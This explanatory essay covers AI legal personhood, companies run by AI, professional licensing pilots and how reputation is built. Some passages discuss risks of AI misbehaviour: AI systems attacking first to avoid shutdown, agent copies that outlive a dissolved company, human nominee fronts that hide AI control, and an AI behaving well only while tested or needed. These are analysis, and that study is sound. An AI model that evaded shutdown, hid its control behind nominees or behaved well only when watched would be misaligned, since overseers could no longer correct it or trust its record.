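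Other legislatures have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Utah's law also denies personhood to plants, bodies of water and the weather. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four states with laws against AI personhood.

These laws do not clearly apply to an ordinary company run by software. They prevent the program from being a legal person, but the company already is one, and it remains one even if its owner takes advice from a chatbot. In a Utah court, a lawyer could argue that a zero-member company effectively gives personhood to an AI, but that argument would be much weaker against a company with a human owner. A law aimed at companies run by software would have to regulate who manages them. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 tried to do this by barring AI systems from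 serving as company officers, directors or managers.

Some states have moved towards algorithmic entities by recognising companies that operate through blockchain software. ECGI's *Personhood for AI Coming to a Jurisdiction Near You* notes that some of these laws allow legal personhood for software with very little human oversight. But most such organisations use passive programs that carry out fixed rules, which are very different from an AI agent that negotiates a lease.

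### Whether machine corporations would make people safer

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose the whole idea in *The Rights Monster*, released on 2 December 2026. Much of the paper argues that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, but its case against machine-only corporations does not depend on that. Hoel and Aguirre expect almost any right granted to AI to lead to further rights, until humans have lost control. They want AI systems to be registered and kept under human control, with decisions that can be read in court, so that nobody can use an AI system to avoid liability.

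Hoel (2026), *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, predicts that individuals, companies and AI systems themselves will demand AI personhood. Companies would have an interest in a legal form that limits their liability. But a slippery-slope argument needs a reason why one step will lead to the next, and companies are a counterexample, because legislatures have let them own property for centuries without giving them a vote.

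*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a related distinction between human rights, which no state may revoke, and corporate personhood, which a state creates and can dissolve. An AI-run corporation therefore has an off-switch, but it only ends the company's legal powers. If a court dissolved an AIC, the company would soon be unable to sign anything new, but a copy of its AI agent on a rented computer abroad would keep running. Delaware's requirement that the owner be able to terminate the AI agent therefore matters more than the power to dissolve the company.

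Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp, had argued in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024) that giving AI systems some rights would protect humans. They consider a future in which capable AI systems have goals that people dislike. People would want to switch these systems off, the systems would know this, and each side would have a reason to strike first. If the systems could own property and enforce contracts, both sides could gain more by trading than by fighting.

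As an invented example, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and the victim gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Now suppose contracts make trade possible, which raises each side's payoff from peace to 5. Attacking a peaceful opponent is now worse than staying peaceful, but a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Contract rights therefore make peace stable once both sides trust it, but they don't create that trust.

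Hoel and Aguirre's worry fits the same example. An AI system that is allowed to own property can become rich, and might use the money to buy computers, factories and influence. If this raised its payoff for a successful attack from 4 to 6, peace, with a payoff of 5, would no longer be stable. Trade might also become less valuable to AI systems once they could do everything people can. Salib and Goldstein's case is therefore strongest while AI systems still need a lot from humans. A legislature that relied on it would want a way to withdraw the rights later, but a right that people could withdraw at will would give an AI system less reason to keep the peace.

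Personhood can be granted in part. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and grant for practical reasons. Delaware's draft does roughly this, since it gives the company the capacity to contract but reserves its lawsuits for the owner.

### Finding out who controls a company

An AI system that could not obtain a company without humans might still use one whose owner or director is a human in name only. A front organisation is a lawful-looking entity that hides who controls it, often behind a nominee, who lends their name as owner or director. Nominees are legal for many purposes, such as when a solicitor holds shares for a client. Investigators become interested when the arrangement conceals the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company.

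Under the US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, about 32 million companies were due to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. LoPucki's complaint that American governments do not know who controls their companies is largely justified while this exemption lasts, so a judge should check whether it still applies at the date of the forecast.

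Britain, by contrast, has had a public register of the people with significant control over companies since 2016, and every company there needs at least one human director. In November 2025, it began requiring directors and controllers to verify their identities, with a year for existing ones to comply. The European Union's Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, but the authorities can still consult them.

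Under a federal rule that took effect in 2018, an American bank opening an account for a company asks for the names of every individual who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. A zero-member company has no such manager it can truthfully name, so it might be unable to open a bank account even if it legally exists.

The firms that set up companies have been less careful. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to these firms in more than 180 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. The experiment is well over a decade old and many countries have since tightened their rules, but it shows that a written rule may have little effect until somebody tests it.

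Investigators look for signs such as a director who appears at hundreds of unrelated companies, or payments that don't match the stated business. Some honest companies show these signs too. Suppose 100 of 100,000 small companies are fronts, and one sign appears in 60% of fronts and 2% of honest companies. Checking for it will flag 60 fronts and 1,998 honest companies, so only about 3% of those flagged are fronts. If a second, unrelated sign appears in half of fronts and 2% of honest companies, checking for both leaves 30 fronts and about 40 honest companies. Investigators can look closely at that many, but they will have missed the other 70 fronts.

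A nominee who takes instructions from an AI system also creates an unusual problem for these checks. The forms require the name of the human who owns the company, and the nominee may truthfully give their own, because software cannot own anything. On paper, the nominee looks like any other small business owner. The nominee's ownership also makes the arrangement precarious for the AI system, because the nominee could empty the company's account at any time and the AI system could not sue to get the money back.

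### What the company form leaves out

A company solves some problems of standing completely and others hardly at all.

| What the AI system needs | Does a valid company supply it? | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| To make a contract | Yes | The other party |
| To own property | Yes | A seller, and a registry for land |
| To sue an unpaid bill | Yes, through whoever may act for the company | In Delaware's draft, the member |
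| A bank account | No | A bank, which will ask about the humans involved |
| A loan | No | A lender |
| A professional licence | No | The licensing body |
| Customers' trust | No | The customers |

Operating through a company works well for a business that buys and sells ordinary goods for immediate payment. It helps much less if the business needs credit, because a new company has no history of paying its debts. It also doesn't qualify the AI to practise medicine, although the company may be able to employ a doctor.

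Limited liability makes borrowing harder still. If an AIC asked a bank for $200,000 to open a shop, the bank would know that it couldn't sue the manager and that the member didn't have to repay the loan, so it would probably ask the member for a guarantee. If the member was itself a small company with few assets, the bank would want a guarantee from the human who owned it.

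## Checking which steps require a licensed human

Some steps in a plan require a licensed human. A company run by software can sign a lease and pay its suppliers, but it can't sit a medical exam. It can hire a licensed person but usually can't do without one. A judge should mark these steps on the list of permissions, then ask how many licensed people the plan needs and how closely each will check what they sign.

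### How a licence works

An occupational licence starts with a law that reserves an activity, such as prescribing antibiotics, for licence holders. The law also sets qualifications, which for an American doctor are a medical degree, national exams and supervised hospital training. A board then issues the licence to a named person, who can't sell it or pass it on to someone else. The board can suspend or revoke it, and prosecutors can charge people who practise without one.

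Skill doesn't replace a licence, and a surgeon whose licence has just expired can't legally practise even though their skill hasn't changed. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Renewal/Reinstatement Form* (2022) warns doctors that practising after a licence expires is a criminal offence.

Naming a license holder gives the board a person to discipline if something goes wrong. A large enough fine on the developer could serve part of the same purpose, so this is a reason to make somebody answerable, but it doesn't prove that a doctor must be the one.

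The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has found for years that a little over a fifth of employed Americans hold a licence. In Utah, 22% of the workforce need one from the state's main licensing division, according to the Utah Legislature. That figure excludes lawyers and schoolteachers, who get their licences from other bodies. Neither figure measures the share of work that needs a licence. Doctors spend hours on notes that someone without a licence could type, and a building crew with no licences may have to wait until an engineer signs the drawings.

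### Titles, acts and roles only a human can fill

Some laws protect only a title. In Britain, anyone may design a house, but only a registered person may trade as an "architect". An AI system can therefore do all the design work, as long as nobody sells it under the protected title. Other laws reserve the act itself for licensed people. In the United States, someone who writes prescriptions without a license breaks the law, whatever they call themselves.

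A few roles can be filled by any human, but only by a human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether inventor is one of them by applying for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS, but its patent office checks little beyond the paperwork. In 2025, Thaler also lost his case for a US copyright on a picture with no human author.

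These cases block less than people often suppose. The British judges remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool. American law similarly allows a patent if a human conceived the invention with an AI system's help. If no human did, the owner can still make and sell the invention, but can't stop rivals from copying it. For a new drug, that could deter whoever would have paid for the trials, although a new active ingredient gets about five years of protection from generic competition regardless of who invented it.

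### When information becomes legal advice

American states define the practice of law differently, but most include representing someone in court, drafting legal documents for them and advising them on how the law applies to their situation. Anyone may usually give general legal information, so a website may tell tenants how many days they have to answer an eviction notice. A chatbot can start with the same information, but if a tenant then uploads her own notice in the same conversation and asks what to do, a reply telling her to file on Thursday and complain about the boiler is much closer to advice.

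Courts were deciding which kinds of legal help require a lawyer long before chatbots. In 1967, New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey to sell *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions not addressed to any particular reader. In 1978, Florida's supreme court let a secretary, Marilyn Brumbaugh, sell divorce forms and type in what customers told her, but not advise them on which forms to use. A federal judge in Texas banned the program Quicken Family Lawyer in 1999. Within months, the legislature permitted such software if it carried a clear warning, and an appeals court threw out the ban. Forecasts of which steps will require a licensed human should therefore account for new legislation as well as court rulings.

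England reserves much less legal work for licensed people. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including conducting litigation and preparing certain property documents, and most legal advice is not among them. So the reply about the boiler might be lawful in England even if it counts as unauthorised practice in Illinois.

Breaking these rules can also void the act. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes *Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because the person who signed it for the plaintiff had no licence. But people may represent themselves, an exemption that is very important for AI. Kalish cites two studies that found text flagged as AI-written in over 18% of self-represented litigants' filings. Detection software makes mistakes, so the figure is rough, but the share has risen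 every year since ChatGPT appeared.

### DoNotPay, Nippon Life and Garfield.Law

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service matched a professional's. The order concerns the company's claims, so it would have been little threat to a rival that made no such claims or had evidence for them.

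Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI accuses it of practicing law without a license. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to Nippon, she asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, it answered yes, and she dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to write her court papers. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports the allegation that she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight other documents in the first case. When the court refused to reopen that case, she began another.

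Nippon Life sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026, according to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026). The company alleges in its complaint interference with the settlement contract, unlicensed practice of law and abuse of process (Nippon Life, 2026). It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*). OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

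Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT for widening access to justice while denying that ChatGPT can know or intend anything. These positions seem compatible insofar as a tool can be useful without intending anything. It is harder to explain how a program can draft an entire brief for one person's case without giving her legal advice. Nippon has a better reply on intent, which is that the defendant is OpenAI, and OpenAI chose how to train the model.

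Nippon may also have picked the weaker statute. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services, but Kalish notes that Nippon relied on an older one aimed at unlicensed individuals. A dismissal might therefore leave the 1917 law largely untested. Dela Torre needed no licence to file her papers, because she was a party to the case. With ChatGPT's help she filed more often than a lawyer would have, but she didn't get the settlement reopened.

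Garfield.Law, by contrast, sought permission. In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from sending a polite reminder for about £2 to taking the claim through the small claims court. The client has to approve each step, and the regulator did not allow the system to propose case law, where language models are prone to inventing cases. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the firm produces. One of the founders, a solicitor, planned to check every document at first and move to sampling later.

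### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. In January 2026, the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a startup whose AI system renews prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* lists exceptions to the state's laws on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

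Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah began with a list of 191 common medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list includes blood thinners, contraceptives, and drugs for blood pressure and asthma, Deseret News (2026) reported. Doctronic left out injections, and the state excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. The system is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

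In the first phase, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review prescriptions soon after the system issues them, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that they check 10% of cases, a much smaller workload than reviewing every prescription. Under the revised agreement, a group of medicines can advance only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

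In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. If the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. After these second reviews, at least one physician had found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The 97% figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because only disagreements got a second opinion, which could only raise the rate. When the system declined to renew, physicians thought it overcautious 31% of the time. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits yet.

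The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. In April, it asked the state to suspend the programme, which some members had called essentially practising medicine without a license, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused, but later set up a working group with the board.

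Even under this exemption, a licensed physician's name is on each prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the physician approves a renewal either directly or through a protocol set for the system, and that the agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession". Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. The office may choose to grant up to two 12-month extensions, so a judge should check whether it has.

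Utah has since allowed AI to issue some initial prescriptions as well as renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's system is allowed to start adults on acne creams but not pills. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. The state has about 40 more proposals to evaluate. The slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* list four options, including a long-term idea, not yet adopted by any state, to license AI systems as physicians after a monitored "digital residency".

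A state can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might be a medical device needing FDA review, and asked whether federal law lets software prescribe at all. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewals. That may be enough for a pilot, but a company planning to treat millions of people would want a firmer assurance, because the FDA could change its position.

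The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill from Representative David Schweikert, would let AI systems prescribe FDA-approved drugs where state law also authorises them, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. This would remove the federal obstacle but leave the fifty state ones. If the bill doesn't become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse.

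### Limits on AI therapy

Since August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what they do with personal information. New York legislators were advancing a bill against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals when Nippon sued OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

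The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so the state can shut down an app called "AI Therapist" much more easily than it can stop someone from talking to a general-purpose chatbot about his divorce.

### What one signatory can do in a day

If a doctor spends 2 minutes on each file and works 8 hours without a break, she can review 480 / 2 = 240 files a day. A service that handles 12,000 renewals a day would need 50 such doctors. At an assumed $150 an hour, review would cost $5 a file. If one file in twenty is difficult and takes 20 minutes, the average rises to 2.9 minutes, each doctor can review only about 165 files a day, and the service needs 73 doctors.

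The same calculation can reveal bulk signing. A doctor who signs 2,880 files in an eight-hour day spends an average of at most ten seconds on each, barely enough to read the patient's name and the dose.

Sampling is an honest way to raise capacity, but it catches fewer mistakes. If the doctor checks one file in ten, her 240 reviews cover 2,400 prescriptions. If the AI system makes a harmful mistake in one file in 200, there will be about 12 mistakes among the 2,400. She will see about one of them, perhaps after the patient has taken the drug.

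Regulators therefore want evidence before they allow sampling. For Legion Health, a second Utah programme that renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before renewal and agree with the system on more than 98% of them. This allows at most four disagreements, and one doctor could do the reviewing in little over a day. Physicians review the next 1,000 after renewal and must agree on more than 99%. Even if none of the 1,250 cases contained a dangerous error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,250, or 240 in every 100,000 renewals. The tests are good at catching a bad system but too small to rule out rare dangerous errors.

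### Comparing the routes

| Route | Likely volume | Who answers for a mistake | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensee reviews each act | About 240 short files a day per person | The licensee and the firm | The supply of licensees |
| A licensee signs in bulk | Thousands a day per person | The licensee, who may lose the licence | Detection by a board, insurer or pharmacist |
| A regulatory exemption | Whatever the agreement allows | The company, and in Utah a named physician too | It is narrow, temporary and easy to end |
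| A jurisdiction with lighter rules | Potentially very large | Depends on local law | The client or the act has to be there |
| Advice to a user who acts alone | Millions of people | Mostly the user, while courts consider developers' liability | The user must be entitled to do the act |

Individual review is the safest assumption for a forecast, because a firm can start it now without a change in the law. It suits work in which the AI system saves the professional a lot of time. If a lawyer used to spend five hours on a contract and now spends 30 minutes checking a draft, she can handle ten times as many contracts under the same licence. Bulk signing is faster, but a forecast that relies on it assumes that nobody will check how many documents each professional signs.

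Exemptions take longer to get than to lose. Applicants in Utah must go through outside review, a product demonstration and negotiation over terms, but the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, lists similar programmes in Texas, Arizona and Delaware. Delaware's draft for AI-run companies would also allow exemptions from licensing. The firm also reports that Senator Ted Cruz has proposed federal waivers lasting up to ten years.

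Moving to a permissive place works better for some acts than others. A company can write advice on English law from anywhere. But American states generally require a doctor to be licensed where the patient is, so Utah's permission doesn't cover treating a patient in Chicago.

Advising a user requires no licence if the user may do the act personally. People can file their own lawsuits and tax returns, but they can't write their own prescriptions for blood thinners. Users also bear the consequences of following the advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's claim that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

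### Whom licensing protects

Supporters of licensing argue that patients and clients can't judge an expert's work until it is too late. Their best evidence comes from cases where the unlicensed alternative was dangerous. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. The American College of Physicians (2026) makes a modern version of this argument in a letter asking Utah's board to preserve physician oversight of AI renewals.

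Critics reply that professions use licences to keep out competitors. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that licensed American workers earn about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that stricter state rules for dentists raised prices but did not improve the teeth of new Air Force recruits. A 2015 White House review concluded that most studies found no improvement in quality. Kalish's history of legal licensing fits both accounts. In 1841 the Illinois court wanted to protect clients from "pretenders", but by the late nineteenth century lawyers also faced competition from corporations.

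Discipline is also weaker in practice than the rules suggest. The Utah Legislature's document reports that some medical professionals on probation violated its conditions and kept practising for many months. Patients also gain little from a doctor's qualifications if they can't get an appointment, and preliminary figures from the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review show that the number of primary care physicians per head fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024.

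On this evidence, licensing protects people best where mistakes are deadly and hard for the customer to spot, and worst where customers can easily judge the result. But the studies all compare licensed people with unlicensed people, not with AI systems. An AI system that made fewer mistakes than the average doctor would weaken the case for requiring a doctor's signature, but if it repeated the same mistake across a million patients, that would strengthen the case. A forecaster doesn't have to settle whether the requirement is justified, because incumbents and safety advocates will often oppose an exemption together, so rules may last well after the technical case for them has gone.

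### Work that needs no licence

Most workers need no licence, and even in the licensed professions much of the valuable work happens before a licensed person has to sign off. An AI system can write software, translate a contract or search for a new drug without a licensing board's approval. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. If one in a hundred of them changed what they did as a result, that would be 400,000 decisions a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 1,600 doctors working eight-hour days. Some people would decide to see a doctor sooner and others to wait.

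## Estimating how long trust takes to earn

Most work needs no licence, but customers still have to decide whom to trust, and they usually judge by past work. Homeowners will give the keys to an empty house to a plumber who has worked on their street for ten years but not to one who arrived in town on Monday, even though the newcomer may be the better plumber. An AI agent starts without a track record almost everywhere, so forecasters have to allow time for it to build one or explain how it will manage without one.

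A useful record has to include occasions when the actor could have gained by cheating, and those may take a long time to come up. If a bookkeeper has handled the petty cash honestly for a year, her employer has learnt that she doesn't steal $50, but not whether she would steal $50,000, because she has never had the chance.

### What good behaviour reveals

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a chain store that faces a series of rivals, each deciding whether to open in one of the store's towns. When a rival opens, the store can start a price war, which hurts both, or give way. The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that fully informed and rational players would never fight for the sake of reputation. The store won't fight the last rival, because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the second-last rival is then pointless too, and the same reasoning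 applies to every earlier rival.

Kreps and Wilson added a little doubt about the store's motives. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys price wars, and each would gain as much from entering peacefully as it would lose in a fight. Even a store that doesn't enjoy price wars would now fight any early challenger to maintain that doubt. The rivals expect this, so with 20 towns, the first 17 stay out and only the last three might enter. Even if the chance is 1%, the first 14 stay out.

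The same logic applies to a borrower who would like to default, but repays small loans on time to get a larger one. This makes a record hard to judge. Rivals learn nothing about the store from seventeen towns where nobody challenged it. They would learn nothing from an early price war either, because both kinds of store would have fought it. They can begin to tell the two kinds apart only near the end, when an ordinary store has little left to protect. If the store ever gives way, it permanently loses its reputation.

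An AI agent that pays a thousand small invoices has shown only that it pays while it needs more business. A test has the same weakness if the AI system can tell that it is a test, because it would lose every later opportunity if it misbehaved. This weakness matters only for a system that plans ahead and has something to hide. A long run of correct work is much better evidence if the worry is ordinary mistakes.

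### The price of being new

A good reputation also has to be worth enough to stop its owner from cashing it in. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, considers sellers whose customers discover the quality only after paying. Such a seller could do bad work once, keep the savings and leave. To prevent this, good work has to sell for more than it costs:

price = *c* + *r* (*c* − *c*₀)

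Here *c* is the cost of good work, *c*₀ is the cost of the worst work anyone may sell, and *r* is the interest rate over one period of production. Suppose a good repair costs $1,000, the worst legal repair costs $600, and *r* is 10%. Good repairs then sell for $1,040. Customers assume a newcomer will do the worst legal repair, so the newcomer must do a good first repair for $600 and loses $400. At that interest rate, the extra $40 from each later repair adds up to a present value of exactly $400.

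If customers take five periods to notice bad work, the price rises to about $1,244. Trust therefore costs most where faults stay hidden longest, as in foundations or pension advice. A higher legal minimum lowers the price. If the worst legal repair costs $800, the newcomer loses only $200 and good repairs sell for $1,020.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked what happens when people can escape a bad reputation by changing their names, which Shapiro's newcomers cannot do. In their model, strangers meet in pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. When names are permanent, people can punish whoever cheated last time, and almost everyone cooperates. When new names are free, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer.

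Cooperation can survive if newcomers put up with established players cheating them some of the time, because a fresh name is then no longer worth having. If newcomers replace a share α of the players each round, the average payoff is about 1 − α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce. With a tenth of the players new each round, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. Honest newcomers are cheated too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. Among people who traded game cards online, for instance, a trader without a reputation had to mail a card first and hope the other would send one back.

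Software makes it even easier to take a new name. A swindler who changes his name keeps his face and fingerprints, but an AI agent can start a copy of itself in seconds, and the copy can open a new account wherever identity checks are weak. A cautious seller should assume that an unknown AI agent may have recently cheated someone under another name.

Charging for each new name would help, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats shuts out poor honest people. They prefer an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace. For AI agents, this raises Arbel and colleagues' problem of how to count copies. The intermediary could avoid it by issuing names only to the people and companies behind the agents, but then trust would depend on their reputations rather than the agents'.

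In practice, a new seller's disadvantage can be small. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer, John Swanson, sell matched pairs of lots of old postcards, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to his usual account and the other to one of seven new accounts. Across 198 pairs, his usual account sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established account about 8.1% more, although the result was only just significant on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.044).

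A new seller could therefore start trading on the first day by giving up about a dollar on a typical lot, since the average starting bid was $13. But a buyer who lost the whole payment would have lost only a small sum. The experiment is good evidence about small purchases on a site that already keeps records, but it is almost no help in estimating what a stranger would pay for a mortgage.

### The rule of three

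For ordinary mistakes, we can calculate how long a record has to be. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

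The table compares ten-minute tasks, which an AI system does 100 at a time, with five-year loans that a lender makes all at once.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials without a failure | Ten-minute tasks | Five-year loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | 10 minutes | 5 years |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 30 minutes | 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 5 hours | 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 7 months | 5 years |

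A single failure raises the number required from 3,000 to about 4,700. That adds three hours to the tasks, but the lender would have to make the extra loans and wait again.

Five years is optimistic for the loans, because no sensible lender would make 3,000 of them at once to an unfamiliar kind of borrower. If it made 30, waited for repayment, then made 300 and finally 3,000, the three rounds would take 15 years. The lender would learn something sooner, since some bad borrowers miss their first payments. But if the whole loan is due at the end, the lender can observe little before then.

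Even an impressive record can prove less than people assume. Resnick and colleagues mention 352 eBay sales by sellers who had at least 500 positive ratings and no negative ones. None of these sales led to a complaint, but by the rule of three, the true complaint rate could still have been as high as 0.85%. Among sellers with clean records but only 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales went badly, so we can't conclude from these figures that the sellers with more ratings were safer.

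The rule also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. An AI agent that has issued 3,000 refunds under $30 without an error has not shown that it can handle a $1 million transfer. Asking 3,000 copies of the agent the same question is closer to one trial than to 3,000.

### Records that depend on the calendar

Some institutions require a minimum period of history, regardless of how much activity it contains. Many lenders use FICO scores to decide whether to lend. To receive a score, an American needs at least one credit account that is six months old and one that a lender has reported on in the past six months, according to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*.

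FICO says it needs at least six months of credit history to make a reliable prediction. But people can get a VantageScore, a competing score, after about a month, so FICO's wait is partly a commercial decision. Six months is also only the time it takes to get a score, and that score may be poor. An AI system can't have a personal credit score, so it would have to rely on its owner's score or a company's separate credit record.

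Earning the trust of one person can take longer. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes an attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless improvement on 29 October 2021 and could change the project's code directly by 30 December 2022, 14 months later. Jia Tan began the attack in February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution, by adding a hidden back door. An engineer, Andres Freund, noticed it, and the public warning followed on 29 March, about five weeks after the attack began.

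Jia Tan's early contributions still look sound, and for more than two years the record was probably what an honest volunteer's would have been. Kreps and Wilson would expect this from someone saving a reputation to use once. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid and overstretched, and several apparently invented people had been complaining to him about the slow progress. Earning trust at a well-staffed project may therefore take longer than the 14 months it took here.

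Faster coding would have made little difference, because progress depended on how quickly Collin gained confidence. But an AI system could help with a hundred projects at once, and the time until at least one maintainer trusts it depends only on whoever is quickest to do so.

### How open-source projects changed their rules

Open-source projects are the best place to see newcomers having to do more to earn trust. They publish their code, and outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer reviews before accepting. An AI tool can now produce a pull request in seconds, but GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* observes that reviewing one takes as much work as ever.

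The effect was already visible in 2025. The networking tool curl had paid outsiders for finding security flaws since 2019. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that more than 15% of submissions used to be genuine, but the share fell below 5% from 2025. Curl's author mainly blamed a flood of poor AI-written reports and ended the payments on 31 January 2026.

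Ghostty, a terminal program, at first asked contributors only to disclose their use of AI. *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* reports that its maintainers tightened the policy in January 2026, after bad pull requests had increased about tenfold. In February, they began requiring newcomers to introduce themselves in their own words and find someone to vouch for them. Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released the system for others to use. According to Willison (2026), people cannot contribute unless someone has vouched for them. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can also combine their lists of trusted contributors, so someone trusted by one project need not start again at the next.

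Other projects set a numerical threshold for trust. The policy Godot (2026) announced for its game engine treats anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests as a new contributor, who needs permission before adding features. It also bans autonomous AI agents. In June, GitHub let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. In October, it added exemptions for accounts above a chosen age or with enough accepted work. A project can therefore measure trust by account age or by accepted contributions, and software can speed up only the contributions.

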